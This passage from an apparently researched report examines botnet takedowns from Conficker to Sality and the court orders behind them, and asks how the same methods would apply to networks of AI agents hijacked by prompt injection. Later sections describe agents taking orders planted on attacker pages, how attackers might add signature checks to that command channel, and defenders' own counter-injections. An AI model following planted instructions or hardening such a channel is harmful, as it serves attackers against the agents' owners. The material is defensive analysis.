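The group therefore kept the author away from most of the botnet but not all of it. All but one of the interviewees who discussed this goal considered the effort at least a qualified success. It is harder to know how much the blocking contributed. The author never seemed to try very hard to find the gaps, and the publicity may have scared the author off. Several members admitted that a determined author would eventually have found an unblocked name. The evidence that blocking worked against versions A and B is still fairly good, because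 computers updated when the industry group missed names, and the Rendon Group knew of no further updates after the industry group stopped missing them.

Blocking the domains cut off the worm's author but did not remove the worm from infected computers. A year after it appeared, between five and 13 million computers still had version A or B. Members described their clean-up record with phrases such as "absolute failure", though one thought the goal had been impossible from the start. The number eventually fell to 600,000, according to Bambenek, but the group had to keep blocking domains in the meantime. By late 2009, some country registries had said they would stop blocking version C's domains because checking them took too much time and the legal position remained unclear.

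The effort also took people away from other threats. Most members were volunteers with full-time jobs who worked on Conficker at night and on weekends. One interviewee, asked whether the community could have handled two such worms at once, suggested that it had already failed to. In the interviewee's view, Zeus, a program that stole bank logins, had grown so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

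### What the members would have done differently

The interviewees most often wished they had prepared for a long campaign. One said nobody started an important piece of technical work because it would have taken six months, and they expected the group to have disbanded by then. For future groups, the interviewees most often recommended shared infrastructure to help private companies work together against new threats. A few also suggested hiring two or three people for the daily tasks, and nobody wanted more than five paid staff. The expense seems small for an operation that depended on getting every domain name right, though some interviewees thought mistakes would have happened even with paid staff.

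They also wanted rules on data to be in place from the beginning. The sinkholes recorded the addresses of millions of infected computers, which security companies could use to sell clean-up services and criminals could use to find victims. The group moved the data to Georgia Tech, a university that the competing companies regarded as neutral, and signed agreements on access. The recommendations for future groups are to choose a neutral host early, agree who may use and publish the data and who gets credit, and check that members comply. Several researchers still thought that the group had made too little use of the data.

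Relations with the US government were another weak point. Researchers had recognised the danger by December or January, but US-CERT, the government's emergency response team, joined the mailing list only in mid-March. Officials had learned about the worm earlier through personal contacts, and different agencies may have received different information. Members complained that they supplied information and got little back, and that officials presented their research in classified briefings without crediting them. They recommended a formal alert procedure and two-way information sharing. They disagreed about how much further the government should be involved, and several warned that it would be harder to work with other countries if the US government took the lead. The government did contribute indirectly by funding SRI's research.

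Piscitello similarly thought that goodwill and personal contacts were too fragile to rely on, but that a purely formal system would exclude people who could not or would not join it. He was more pessimistic about the blocking itself, because a malware author can add domains more easily than registries can organise to block them.

### What registries and registrars must do today

Much of what registries did against Conficker was voluntary. Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registries and registrars to act against what ICANN calls DNS abuse. The term covers malware, botnets, phishing, the redirection of users to fraudulent sites, and spam that delivers any of these.

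A registrar that has "actionable evidence" that one of its domains is being used for such abuse must promptly take reasonable steps to stop or disrupt it. ICANN's *Advisory* defines actionable evidence as enough readily available information to make a reasonable determination. At a minimum, a registry must send the evidence to the registrar or act against the domain itself. The contracts set no deadline, and ICANN judges case by case whether a company acted quickly enough. A company that does not correct a breach can lose its contract.

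One of ICANN's examples closely resembles Conficker. The police bring a registry a list of domain names that a botnet will use, most of them still unregistered. Within six hours of confirming the evidence, the registry starts redirecting the existing names and creating the others so that the criminals cannot register them. Creating names normally requires a Security Response Waiver, a formal version of the exemption that Joffe had to request in 2009. The registry can apply for the waiver afterwards if there is no time to do so first.

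These duties would have covered only part of the Conficker operation. ICANN's contracts do not bind country registries, which ran most of version C's top-level domains. The clauses also apply to registered names, but most names that a domain generation algorithm produces are unregistered. Blocking those names before anyone registers them still depends largely on voluntary cooperation or a court order.

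Coordination between registries is still a problem. The *DNS Abuse Small Team Report* (GNSO, August 2025), from the ICANN body that makes policy for generic domains, listed it as one of three gaps to address first. Formal policy work began on the other two. ICANN (2025) reported that most commenters also wanted work on generated domains to continue, but disagreed on whether the result should be binding. Webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026) reported that by June 2026 a working group was considering a faster route outside the full policy process.

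ICANN's *CPH DNS Abuse Comm Update* (2026), the transcript of a March 2026 meeting, shows that much of the system is still improvised. John Crain, who worked on the Conficker response at ICANN, said that registries have no agreed way to judge whether a list of names is reliable or comes from a trustworthy source. Many also block names by hand and never release them, so some have lists of hundreds of thousands of names that may no longer need blocking. Algorithms have also become harder to deal with, because some now produce names that look like those of legitimate businesses, and criminals deliberately include names that innocent people already own. The waivers seem to work, since Crain could not recall ICANN ever refusing one.

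### What carries over to agent networks

Domain blocking would help against some agent networks. If hijacked agents fetched their orders from a domain the attacker owned, as they could with AgentWorm, a single registrar could cut off the orders by suspending the domain. An attacker could respond by having the agents run a domain generation algorithm, but because the algorithm is ordinary code, defenders could run it too and work out the domains in advance, as they did with Conficker.

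Blocking a domain is impractical when the orders are on a shared site such as GitHub, because registrars and registries can suspend only the whole domain, including every page and subdomain under it. When someone has abused a legitimate site, ICANN's guidance suggests considering notifying its owner or host instead, which leaves the company that runs the site to deal with the problem.

Even when an attacker owns a domain, a registrar could reasonably doubt whether using it to serve plain text to hijacked agents counts as DNS abuse. ICANN defines a botnet as a collection of malware-infected computers that obey a remote attacker, but a hijacked agent may contain only planted instructions and no malware in the usual sense. ICANN's guidance has no example that settles the question.

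Claiming names before the attacker does could also work against the made-up names that Spira and colleagues studied. Defenders could question the models repeatedly and ask GitHub or ClawHub to reserve the names that come up most often, but the list would always be incomplete. Conficker's algorithm gave every computer the same 50,000 names on a given date, whereas a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next and change when its developer updates it.

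A takedown of an agent network could be organised in a similar way. Analysts could extract the API keys, pages and add-ons from captured instructions and send each company the items it controls, as the Conficker researchers did with the registries. A small paid staff could check that every company had acted. The organisers would need a neutral place to store data even more than the Conficker group did in 2009, because an agent's records can include its owner's emails and files as well as an internet address.

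Companies may be less willing to join a takedown of compromised AI agents. Most of Conficker's domain names were gibberish that nobody wanted to buy, so registries lost little besides staff time by blocking them. A model provider that suspends hijacked accounts loses paying customers. Most of the companies that Spira and colleagues contacted also said that someone else was responsible. In 2009, by contrast, the three main registry companies agreed to block the names in their domains even though the flaw was in Windows.

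Defenders might also have much less time to act against an agent network. Conficker's algorithm fixed the domain names in advance, so the group could eventually send registries lists that covered several months. If an operator chooses each new page by hand, defenders can't calculate it in advance and may learn of it only after agents have started reading it. Companies would then need to have their contacts, standards of evidence and legal permissions ready before the attack, whereas the Conficker group had time to work most of these out as it went along.

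## Sinkholes and peer-to-peer botnets

Defenders who only block a botnet's domain cut off the operator but learn nothing about the infected computers. If they point the domain at a sinkhole instead, as the Conficker group did, the bots connect to the defenders' server and reveal where they are.

### How a sinkhole works

Sinkholing starts with the address where bots look for orders. If it is a domain, the registry or registrar changes the domain's record to point to the defenders' server. If it is an IP address, the hosting company or network operator has to redirect the traffic. Shadowserver (2025), a non-profit foundation that runs sinkholes for police forces free of charge, notes that this typically happens under a court order.

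The bots keep contacting the address on their usual schedule. The sinkhole logs the time and source IP address of each connection, along with whatever the malware transmits about itself, such as its version or an identifier for the machine. Stolen data no longer reaches the operator by this route, and the bots get no new orders.

The internet provider that assigned an IP address can usually look up which customer had it at that moment, so Shadowserver sorts the log by network and sends each network's owner a daily list of infected addresses. National response teams receive the lists for their countries, and one of them, NCSC Ireland, publishes a guide to the malware names in the reports. The provider then has to find and warn the customer, who has to act on the warning.

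By the end of 2024, more than 9,000 organisations and 201 national teams were receiving Shadowserver's reports. Direct subscriptions covered about half of the world's networks, but only 29% of those in Asia. Networks without a subscription receive a warning only if a national team forwards it. Shadowserver's sister organisation, the Registrar of Last Resort, holds malicious domains. In 2020 it helped Shadowserver and its partners deal with the millions of domains that the Necurs botnet might have used.

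Sinkholes often have to run for years. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* records that in May 2018 the FBI and its partners sinkholed VPNFilter, which infected routers and similar devices. Nearly four years later, Shadowserver was still sending out daily lists of infected devices. It put its running costs at about $5 million a year and said that less than 1% of subscribers helped fund it. The British government paid for much of its core work.

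A sinkhole also misses every computer that stopped connecting before the redirection. To warn the owners of those computers, defenders need the criminals' records. Shadowserver's *Rhadamanthys Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2025) came from databases that police had obtained from the operators of a password-stealing program. The databases listed more than 525,000 infections over about eight months. Some of those computers may have been clean by the time of the report, but the stolen passwords could still have been in use.

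### Botnets with no server to redirect

In a peer-to-peer botnet, the bots get their commands from one another, so defenders have no domain to redirect. Each bot keeps a list of other infected machines, its peers, and the operator can send a new command to a few bots, which pass it on.

Defenders can attack the peer lists instead. Machines go offline all the time, so a bot has to keep replacing dead peers with live ones. Defenders study the malware until they can imitate a bot, then connect their own machines to the network and advertise them as peers. They also get the bots to remove real peers from their lists. Once a bot's list contains only the defenders' machines, the bot no longer receives anything from the operator, and the defenders can log it as they would with an ordinary sinkhole.

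As with Conficker, this does not usually let defenders give the bots orders. Many operators sign their orders or programs with a secret key, and each bot checks the signature with a matching public key. Defenders can copy the public key from any infected computer, but it cannot be used to produce signatures, so they cannot forge an order to uninstall the malware. Peer lists often lack this protection, which is why defenders can still change which machines a bot talks to. Even with the secret key, defenders would need legal authority to send commands to other people's computers.

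Defenders used the method in their second attempt against Kelihos, in March 2012. Sophos describes how false entries spread from bot to bot until they replaced the whole peer list on the infected machines. This isolated the old bots, but the criminals could still infect other computers and rebuild quickly.

### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus stole bank logins and installed Cryptolocker, a program that encrypted victims' files for ransom. The US Justice Department acted against both on 30 May 2014, with help from police forces and security companies. CrowdStrike, one of those companies, worked on the technical side and explains it in *GameOver* (2014).

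The bots had a backup channel. If none of its known peers answered, a bot turned to a domain generation algorithm that produced 1,000 names a week across six top-level domains. Defenders who attacked only the peer lists would have pushed the bots onto those domains, where the operators could pick them up again. They therefore had to do three things together:

- They reconstructed the algorithm and sinkholed its domains, using one list for Russia's .ru and another for the other five endings.
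- They released a peer list that spread through the network and kept the operators from adding new peers.
- They disrupted the operators' own servers, so that the operators could not fight back in the first few hours.

In July the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with the substitute server. The department was reporting on its own operation, but it had the server's logs as evidence.

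The effect on Cryptolocker was more immediate. The program had to contact its operators' server to set up the encryption keys, and it found that server through generated domains. Once those domains were redirected to a sinkhole, a newly infected computer could not complete the exchange, so its files stayed readable. A sinkhole can therefore prevent harm directly when malware needs its command channel to do damage.

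### Sality

Sality had been running for 23 years when defenders cut it off on 31 August 2026. It began as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread when people copied them over shared drives and USB sticks. Later versions formed two separate peer-to-peer networks, run by the same operator and used only to install other malware. For the last eight years this was mostly EggJagger, which replaces cryptocurrency addresses the user copies with the operator's own. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) estimates that the operator stole at least $150,000 this way. That is a small sum for a botnet of this age, but the network needed hardly any upkeep.

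CrowdStrike carried out the technical operation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* lists the other participants, including the FBI, the Pentagon's criminal investigators, Europol, Eurojust and police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. Shadowserver took on victim notification.

The method exploited a routine check that each Sality bot ran every 40 minutes to see whether the machines on its list were still online. The bot raised the reputation of machines that answered and removed any that repeatedly failed to. The bots did not check who a peer was, so any publicly reachable machine that answered correctly could join. CrowdStrike interfered with the checks to make the bots discard their real peers, then filled the gaps with sinkholes. It began with the "super peers", the publicly reachable machines that relayed orders to the rest.

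Most infected machines sat behind firewalls or home routers, where CrowdStrike could not contact them. CrowdStrike had to wait for these machines to contact a sinkhole during their own checks, and then it emptied their peer lists. Meanwhile, the police targeted the web addresses from which bots downloaded new malware, because a bot that already had a list of those addresses could have used it without any peers.

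The operator could not send out a repaired version of Sality. Because the malware lived inside other program files, a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, and the botnet would have split. According to CrowdStrike, the protocol had the same weaknesses in 2026 as 20 years earlier. The amount of work involved may partly explain why nobody had exploited them sooner. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* reports that a CrowdStrike researcher called this botnet takeover the most complex the company had ever done.

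CrowdStrike considers the isolation permanent, which is plausible for the machines it reached. But infected files can still spread Sality to new computers, and the operator could in principle get back in through the same openness that CrowdStrike used, so the sinkholes will probably have to stay in place for a long time. The malware that Sality had already installed also keeps working, because EggJagger, unlike Cryptolocker, apparently needs no further contact with its operator to do harm. The police announced no arrests, and The Record noted that the operator, whom CrowdStrike places in the Russian region of Bashkortostan, may try to rebuild.

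Defenders can use the signing keys to find infected computers. The malware for each of the two networks had that network's public key built in, and CrowdStrike published rules that search a computer's memory for these keys. Companies can also check their network logs for traffic to one of the sinkholes, which all infected machines now contact. Neither method depends on a warning from an internet provider.

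### Counting infected machines

A sinkhole counts connections and addresses, which are only loosely related to the number of infected computers. Many internet providers regularly give customers new addresses. If 1,000 infected computers each get a new address every day, a sinkhole could log 30,000 addresses in a month. Conversely, 200 infected computers that share one office connection appear as a single address. Researchers' monitoring programs also end up in the logs because they imitate bots.

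An identifier in the malware helps with the first two problems but not the third. Each GameOver Zeus infection had its own identifier, but some monitoring systems announced many identifiers from one address. CrowdStrike removed duplicates of both identifiers and addresses, accepting that it would miss some real infections behind shared connections, and called the result a lower bound.

| Botnet | Figure | What it counts |
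|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus | More than 2 million | Infected machines cut off by early June 2014, according to CrowdStrike |
| GameOver Zeus | 350,000 | Infected computers connected to the substitute server, according to a Justice Department attorney in court that June |
| Sality | More than 11 million | IP addresses linked to the botnet over its lifetime, according to Europol |
| Sality | Up to 1 million | Infected machines at its peak, according to Europol |
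| Sality | More than 15,000 | Infected machines at the time of the disruption, according to CrowdStrike |

The two figures for GameOver Zeus differ by a factor of almost six, even though CrowdStrike tried not to overcount. The attorney may have counted only the computers that were active at the time, but neither account confirms or rules this out.

The Sality figures are compatible because they measure different things, but they are easy to confuse. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) correctly reports Europol's figure of 11 million as addresses. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Sality had infected more than 11 million devices, apparently counting each address as a device. That number makes the operation seem more than 700 times as large as it was.

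Counts of AI tools already have a similar problem. In November 2026 Shadowserver began daily scans for 15 "attack frameworks", programs that let a language model find and exploit weaknesses in other people's systems. Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* reports about 4,200 copies exposed to the internet on 23 November, up from just under 3,700 the day before. But over two weeks, Shadowserver's decoy servers recorded attacks or probes from only about 80 addresses that it identified as running such tools. The larger number is a poor measure of how many were attacking anyone, and better scanning may explain part of the one-day rise. The scans also count tools that people chose to install, not hijacked agents.

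### Registering the names that models make up

An agent network may have no peer list for defenders to corrupt. AgentWorm, for example, spread through whatever chats the agents shared. Defenders would have to place themselves somewhere agents already visit.

One such place is a made-up project or add-on name, which a defender could register before an attacker does. Both sides can start with GitHub's public lists of trending projects to find the most likely names. A GitHub account is free, so defenders would avoid the daily bill that Support Intelligence faced for Conficker's domains.

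The defender would learn little about the agents that arrived. GitHub shows a project's owner how often people have copied it, but not their names or IP addresses. The defender would also receive hardly any private data, because an agent that downloads a project does not normally upload anything. The defender could leave a notice in the project saying that the name is wrong and linking to the real one. To learn more, the defender would have to add instructions that make the agent report back, as an attacker would. Spira and colleagues used such instructions in their experiments, but only on their own agents.

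GitHub and ClawHub are in a better position than an outside defender. Their servers already receive requests for names that do not exist, including people's typing errors, so they could see which invented names are common without registering anything. They could reserve those names, as ClawHub was considering. This would protect agents from future attacks, but it would not reach agents already hijacked.

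### Taking over an abandoned page

Defenders could reach hijacked agents more easily if the agents fetch their orders from a web address and the attacker lets the domain expire. A defender who registers the domain would receive every later request. Defenders could also register the abandoned domain of a harmless page that agents consult regularly, to keep attackers from taking it over.

The Dutch security firm Eye Security did this in 2026 for ordinary software. It noticed a client's laptop trying to contact an expired domain used by the updater of Time4Popcorn, an abandoned film-streaming program. The updater did not verify what it downloaded, so whoever owned the domain could have run any code, with the highest privileges, on computers running the updater, without having to infect them first. Eye Security registered the domain, discovered millions of vulnerable devices, some of them on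 government and corporate networks, and later handed control of the domain to Shadowserver.

With agents, the log would contain IP addresses and times, but the addresses might be less useful. For an assistant like OpenClaw that runs on its owner's computer, the log would show the address of the owner's internet connection, and the usual warning through the provider could work. Many business agents run in a cloud company's data centre, so the address would lead to that company, which would have to work out which customer was responsible.

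The defender could also receive much more than addresses. If the attacker had told the agents to send back what they found, the sinkhole would now receive emails, documents and passwords belonging to the agents' owners and to people who had written to them. A defender can limit the damage by keeping only the address and time, but this discards details that would help identify victims in a shared data centre.

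### Redirecting requests at a model provider

A model provider could build a sinkhole without taking over any address. After identifying the requests that belong to an attack, it would return a fixed, harmless answer instead of passing them to the usual model. The account would still appear to work, so the attacker might take longer to notice than if the provider had cancelled it.

The provider would see far more than an ordinary sinkhole operator. An agent typically sends the model its instructions, recent conversation and the contents of files or emails it has just read, so that the model can choose the next step. This data would often include the planted instructions. The provider also knows which account is paying, so it could warn a hijacked agent's owner. It already receives this private data in normal service, but employees investigating an attack might read messages that nobody would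 otherwise have looked at, and sharing those messages with other companies or the police would expose them further.

Separating the attacker's requests from the owner's is harder than redirecting a criminal domain. An agent may answer its owner's email and carry out the attacker's task in the same conversation, and a false answer to one of the owner's requests could ruin legitimate work. Returning false answers is better suited to programs like CLOSEDQUORUM, because all their requests serve the attacker. Even there, one provider acting alone might achieve nothing. With all four of CLOSEDQUORUM's models in use, three providers would have to return the same harmless action to be sure of winning the vote.

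Security companies have tried a related technique using honeypots, decoy servers that pose as AI systems. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Already Scanning For Your AI Deployments and Middleware* describes how the firm GreyNoise used them to record two campaigns between October 2025 and January 2026. In one, the callers were looking for badly configured servers that might give them free access to commercial models. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* reports that this campaign involved 80,469 sessions in eleven days, from two IP addresses. But honeypots attract people and programs that search for targets, and a hijacked agent has no reason to call a decoy because it already has a working connection to its model.

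### Channels without signatures

Sality's bots accepted anyone as a peer but checked the signature on the programs they received. A hijacked agent that reads its orders from a web page may not verify them at all. Defenders who gained control of the page could post a single message saying that the task is over and that the agent should delete the planted lines from its instructions and inform its owner. Signature checks prevented defenders from sending their own orders to GameOver Zeus and Sality bots.

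Such a message would not work every time. The attackers' own instructions often failed in the AgentWorm tests, and there is no obvious reason a defender's text would be more reliable. An agent might delete the wrong lines or refuse to change its own settings. The message would itself be a prompt injection, so it would raise the same legal problem as any command sent to someone else's computer.

Rival criminals could also take over a network this way. A rival who registers an expired command domain gains control of the whole network without having to hijack any agents individually. If the agents read commands from a page where strangers can post comments, a rival could post commands there without waiting for the domain to expire. Defenders who plan to take over such a page therefore have a reason to move quickly and to keep paying for the domain afterwards.

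Attackers can close this gap. Most of the relevant agents can run code, so an attacker could plant instructions to check a signature with a short script before following any new text. This would protect the command channel much as it does in a conventional botnet, but the agent could still come across persuasive instructions in the next email or web page it reads.

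## Court orders and seizures

Most registries blocked Conficker's domains voluntarily, but many other takedowns have depended on court orders. The best-documented orders come from American courts, partly because Verisign, which runs .com, is based in Virginia.

### Microsoft's secret lawsuit against Waledac

In early 2010 Microsoft wanted to cut off the Waledac botnet, which it believed could send more than 1.5 billion spam emails a day. US law normally gives defendants notice before a court acts against them, but Waledac's operators could have used the warning to move the botnet and destroy evidence. In *DNS Abuse*, Microsoft lawyer Boscovich describes how the company avoided giving notice by getting an *ex parte* temporary restraining order, a short-term order that a judge grants after hearing only one side. The applicant has to show that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm.

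Microsoft sued 27 "John Does" in Verisign's home district, and the judge granted the order under seal on 22 February. Verisign then switched off the botnet's .com domains. Microsoft's *Cracking Down on Botnets* gives their number as 277, though a later post gives 276. Microsoft had four days to act before it had to notify the defendants by email, fax, personal delivery and a public website. Nearly all the domains had come from Chinese registrars, and delivering papers abroad under international treaties would have been slow.

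A private company can sue only over a legal wrong done to it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ensuring Botnets Are Not “Too Big to Investigate”*, Microsoft's botnet suits rely on trademark law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. They also use the All Writs Act, which lets a court issue orders needed to make its decisions effective. Such orders can bind companies that have done nothing wrong, such as Verisign. In a later Microsoft case, the *Order to Show Cause re Preliminary Injunction* also lists trespass and unjust enrichment.

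Waledac's operators never appeared in court. Microsoft presented evidence that they knew about the case and had tried to flood its law firm with junk traffic and threatened a researcher. On 27 October 2010, eight months after the first order, the judge gave Microsoft permanent ownership of the domains by default. The order covered only the domains, so Microsoft and outside researchers had to disrupt the peer-to-peer layer separately. Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010) reported that the botnet's communications were still disabled, but about 58,000 IP addresses still showed infections at the end of August 2010.

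### The order to stop Coreflood

In April 2011 the US government asked a court for permission to send commands to computers infected with Coreflood, something Microsoft had not done. Coreflood recorded keystrokes and stole bank logins, and it kept collecting data even when its command servers did not answer, so switching off the servers would have left the victims exposed.

Federal prosecutors in Connecticut used both criminal and civil law against the Coreflood botnet. They seized five command servers under search warrants and 29 domains under a seizure warrant, and they sued 13 unnamed defendants to get a restraining order. The suit relied on two statutes that let the Attorney General ask a court to stop ongoing fraud and illegal interception of communications. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* explains that the order let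 the government run substitute servers and answer infected computers in the United States with a command that made the malware stop.

The criminals had built this command into the malware. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) notes that many newer botnets checked who had sent a command, but Coreflood was too old to do so. The malware restarted whenever the computer did, so the servers had to keep repeating the command.

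The government accepted several limits. It sent the stop command only to computers in the United States, let owners opt out, and did not collect the contents of what Coreflood transmitted. It planned to uninstall the malware only for identified victims who agreed in writing.

Eleven days after the order, the *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reported that daily signals from infected computers had fallen by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% in other countries. Prosecutors presented the difference as evidence that the order worked. But the foreign computers never received the stop command, so most of the US decline probably had other causes. Coreflood could no longer update itself anywhere, which gave antivirus companies time to catch up. American owners had also received more warnings than foreign ones, which may explain part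 of the difference.

The stop command gave victims time. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could investigate and repair them without data leaking in the meantime. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* records that the court then extended the order as a preliminary injunction.

### One warrant for computers in many districts

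Before investigators can free an infected computer, they sometimes need information from it, such as which version of the malware it has. Collecting that information may count as a search, which requires a warrant. Until December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally allowed judges to authorize searches only in their own districts. Searching computers in a nationwide botnet could have required identical warrant applications in all 94 judicial districts.

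The Justice Department proposed a change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure in September 2013. The Supreme Court approved it in April 2016, and it took effect on 1 December after Congress did not block it. A single magistrate judge can now authorise remote searches of hacked computers if they are in five or more districts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures*, the investigation must concern the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that deals with damage to computers, and the computers must have been damaged without authorisation. Coppage's *The New Rule 41* describes a separate amendment for computers whose location is hidden by technical means.

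Four months later the department used the new rule against Kelihos, a spam botnet that had survived earlier takedowns. It planned to corrupt the bots' peer lists, as defenders had in 2012, and have Verisign and Afilias redirect three backup domains to an FBI sinkhole. It relied mainly on the same two civil statutes as in the Coreflood case. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion* (2017), prosecutors said they were also seeking a search warrant "in an abundance of caution", in case a judge considered any of the technical measures a search or seizure.

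Prosecutors secretly filed the memorandum in Alaska on 4 April 2017, and the restraining order in *United States v. Levashov* (2017) is dated the next day. The court could act this quickly because the investigation had already taken years. The FBI had learned that the alleged operator, Peter Levashov, had left Russia for Spain, and it timed the takedown to coincide with his arrest. This avoided the main weakness of the Waledac case, in which the operators stayed free.

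### The 2026 operations against four botnets and NetNut

On 19 March 2026, investigators from the US Defense Department seized domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure belonging to four botnets: Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The operators had infected more than three million devices, mostly webcams, video recorders and routers, and sold access to them for attacks that flood websites with traffic. Some attacks reached a record of about 30 terabits per second. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* cites seizure warrants as the legal basis for taking the infrastructure and does not mention any commands to the infected devices.

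Police in Canada and Germany acted at the same time against suspected operators. The Justice Department thanked 20 companies and other organisations for their help, including Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, Google and PayPal. One of them, Akamai, had been collecting intelligence and disrupting command servers since late 2025, so the seizures followed months of joint work. CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices* reported that the authorities had not formally announced any arrests.

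KimWolf had spread through residential proxy networks, which route customers' traffic through other people's home internet connections. In July the FBI and Google acted against one of the largest, NetNut. Google (2026) estimated that NetNut controlled at least two million devices. Its software came preinstalled on some TV boxes and reached other devices through apps that hid it from users.

On 2 July the FBI and the criminal investigation division of the US tax authority seized hundreds of domains. Google closed the accounts that NetNut had used to control its devices, and set Android's built-in protection to disable apps that contained the software. It closed the accounts under its own terms of service, which did not require a court order. To take somebody else's domain, a company needs a court or a willing registry. iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* reports that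 Google took legal action in January to get the domains of IPIDEA, a competitor of NetNut, taken down.

The takedown was incomplete. Qurium, a non-profit that had been monitoring the network, reported in *#Op NutCracker* that traffic had fallen sharply but major parts were still running, mainly in European data centres. The FBI's notice appeared on netnut.com, while the main sales site, netnut.io, stayed online. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) cites outside experts who explained that differences between registrars and jurisdictions can delay a seizure. Google warned that NetNut might rebuild by buying capacity from competitors, as IPIDEA had done.

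Unlike the other botnets here, NetNut has a publicly traded owner, the Israeli company Alarum Technologies. Alarum said it would cooperate with the investigation. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Alarum's shares fell by roughly 67% in about a week. *FBI Probes Whether Alarum Unit Is Behind Co-Opted Home Devices* (Bleiberg, 2026) reported that the FBI was still investigating whether an Alarum subsidiary had a role in hijacking the devices. The seizure therefore did serious commercial damage before any court had decided whether the company was at fault.

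### The No-IP seizure

Microsoft's worst mistake with these methods came in 2014. Criminals were using the naming service No-IP to control two malware families, Bladabindi and Jenxcus. Microsoft got a restraining order from a federal court in Nevada without telling No-IP, and on 30 June it took over more than 20 of the company's domains. It planned to block about 18,000 malicious names and let the rest work normally.

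The filtering failed, and No-IP said that about four million hostnames belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working. Many customers used the service for ordinary purposes like reaching a home camera or a small company's server. Microsoft blamed a technical error and returned the domains within days.

The companies announced a settlement on 9 July. Microsoft accepted that No-IP's owner, Vitalwerks, had not knowingly helped the criminals, and said it regretted the outages. Vitalwerks agreed to disable the malicious names permanently. It had complained from the beginning that it would have done so if Microsoft had asked.

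A hearing with both sides might have prevented the outage, since No-IP knew how much traffic its domains carried. The usual reason for secrecy was also weak here. Waledac's operators would probably have moved their botnet if they had known about the lawsuit, but No-IP was an established company with no reason to do the same. Microsoft could have contacted No-IP confidentially and gone to court only if the company refused to help.

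### Objections to takedown orders

Secret hearings raise a due process problem. *Microsoft Gets Hundreds Of Domains Shut Down By A Federal Court* (2010), a post on the trade blog TheDomains, stressed that the owners of the Waledac domains got no notice before losing them. Defendants in botnet cases also rarely appear later, so nobody may ever challenge the evidence. Supporters reply that the first order is temporary, that a judge reviews sworn evidence, and that defendants can contest the order once they receive notice. This is a good answer when criminals registered the domains themselves, but it does little for No-IP's customers, who lost service before they could object.

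It is also unclear how much evidence the government needs. In the Kelihos memorandum, prosecutors acknowledged that courts disagree about whether the government needs only probable cause or must show that the violations are more likely than not. They argued that the evidence against Levashov met both standards.

Jurisdiction is harder to justify when most of the infected computers are abroad. Only 5% to 10% of Kelihos victims were in the United States, and the alleged operator, Levashov, was a Russian citizen. Prosecutors argued that he had deliberately targeted people in Alaska, infected computers there and misused the domains of local companies and agencies. This argument supports the court's power over Levashov but does not settle what an American judge may authorise on a computer in another country. That uncertainty may explain why prosecutors confined the Coreflood stop command to American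 computers.

Critics also object to the government accessing innocent people's computers. KrebsOnSecurity (2011) quoted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calling the Coreflood operation "an extremely sketchy action to take", and cited the right to opt out in reply. The change to Rule 41 provoked a broader dispute. A warrant must normally specify what officers will search, and the judge must have authority over the place. ABA Journal wrote that the amended rule effectively removes both requirements in hacking cases. Others feared that prosecutors would choose sympathetic judges.

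The Justice Department answered these objections in *Additional Considerations Regarding the Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules*. It said the amendment determines only which court hears an application and does not change the constitutional requirements for a search. Police may already search a victim's property for evidence of a crime. The department admitted that online operations can never be free of unintended harm, but said it tests its tools first.

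The department is right about the text of the rule. But it argued for the amendment because filing 94 applications was practically impossible, so in practice the change enables searches that the old rule prevented. Victims' protection therefore depends heavily on one judge's examination of the technical plan. The No-IP case suggests that a judge who hears only from the applicant can miss an important flaw.

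### What a court could order a model provider to do

Requests to preserve records are the easiest to justify. While investigators seek a court order for the contents, US law lets them require providers of communications and remote computing services to keep existing records for 90 days, with one extension. Courts have not settled whether this law covers every model provider, but they can also order preservation in civil cases. In May 2025, in the copyright suit between *The New York Times* and OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

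That order covered a huge number of people who were not involved in the lawsuit. An order against an agent network could be much narrower, for example by listing stolen API keys or a distinctive sentence from the planted instructions. Neither order can recover data that the provider never stored, and some business customers' contracts limit storage.

A court could probably also order a provider to close an attacker's account. In the Kelihos case, the government asked for orders to two registries it had not accused of anything. Its memorandum cites Microsoft's 2013 case against the ZeroAccess botnet, in which a Texas court ordered 45 internet providers to block certain addresses. Under the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *United States v. New York Telephone Co.*, judges may require a third party to help carry out a lawful order if the help is necessary and the burden is not unreasonable.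 Closing one account is a small burden for a model provider. Most providers would do it without an order, as Google did with NetNut's accounts.

No court is known to have ordered a model provider to close accounts as part of a botnet takedown. The nearest case began in December 2024, when Microsoft sued people who had used stolen API keys to access its AI service. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft controlled the service, so it could revoke the keys without an order.

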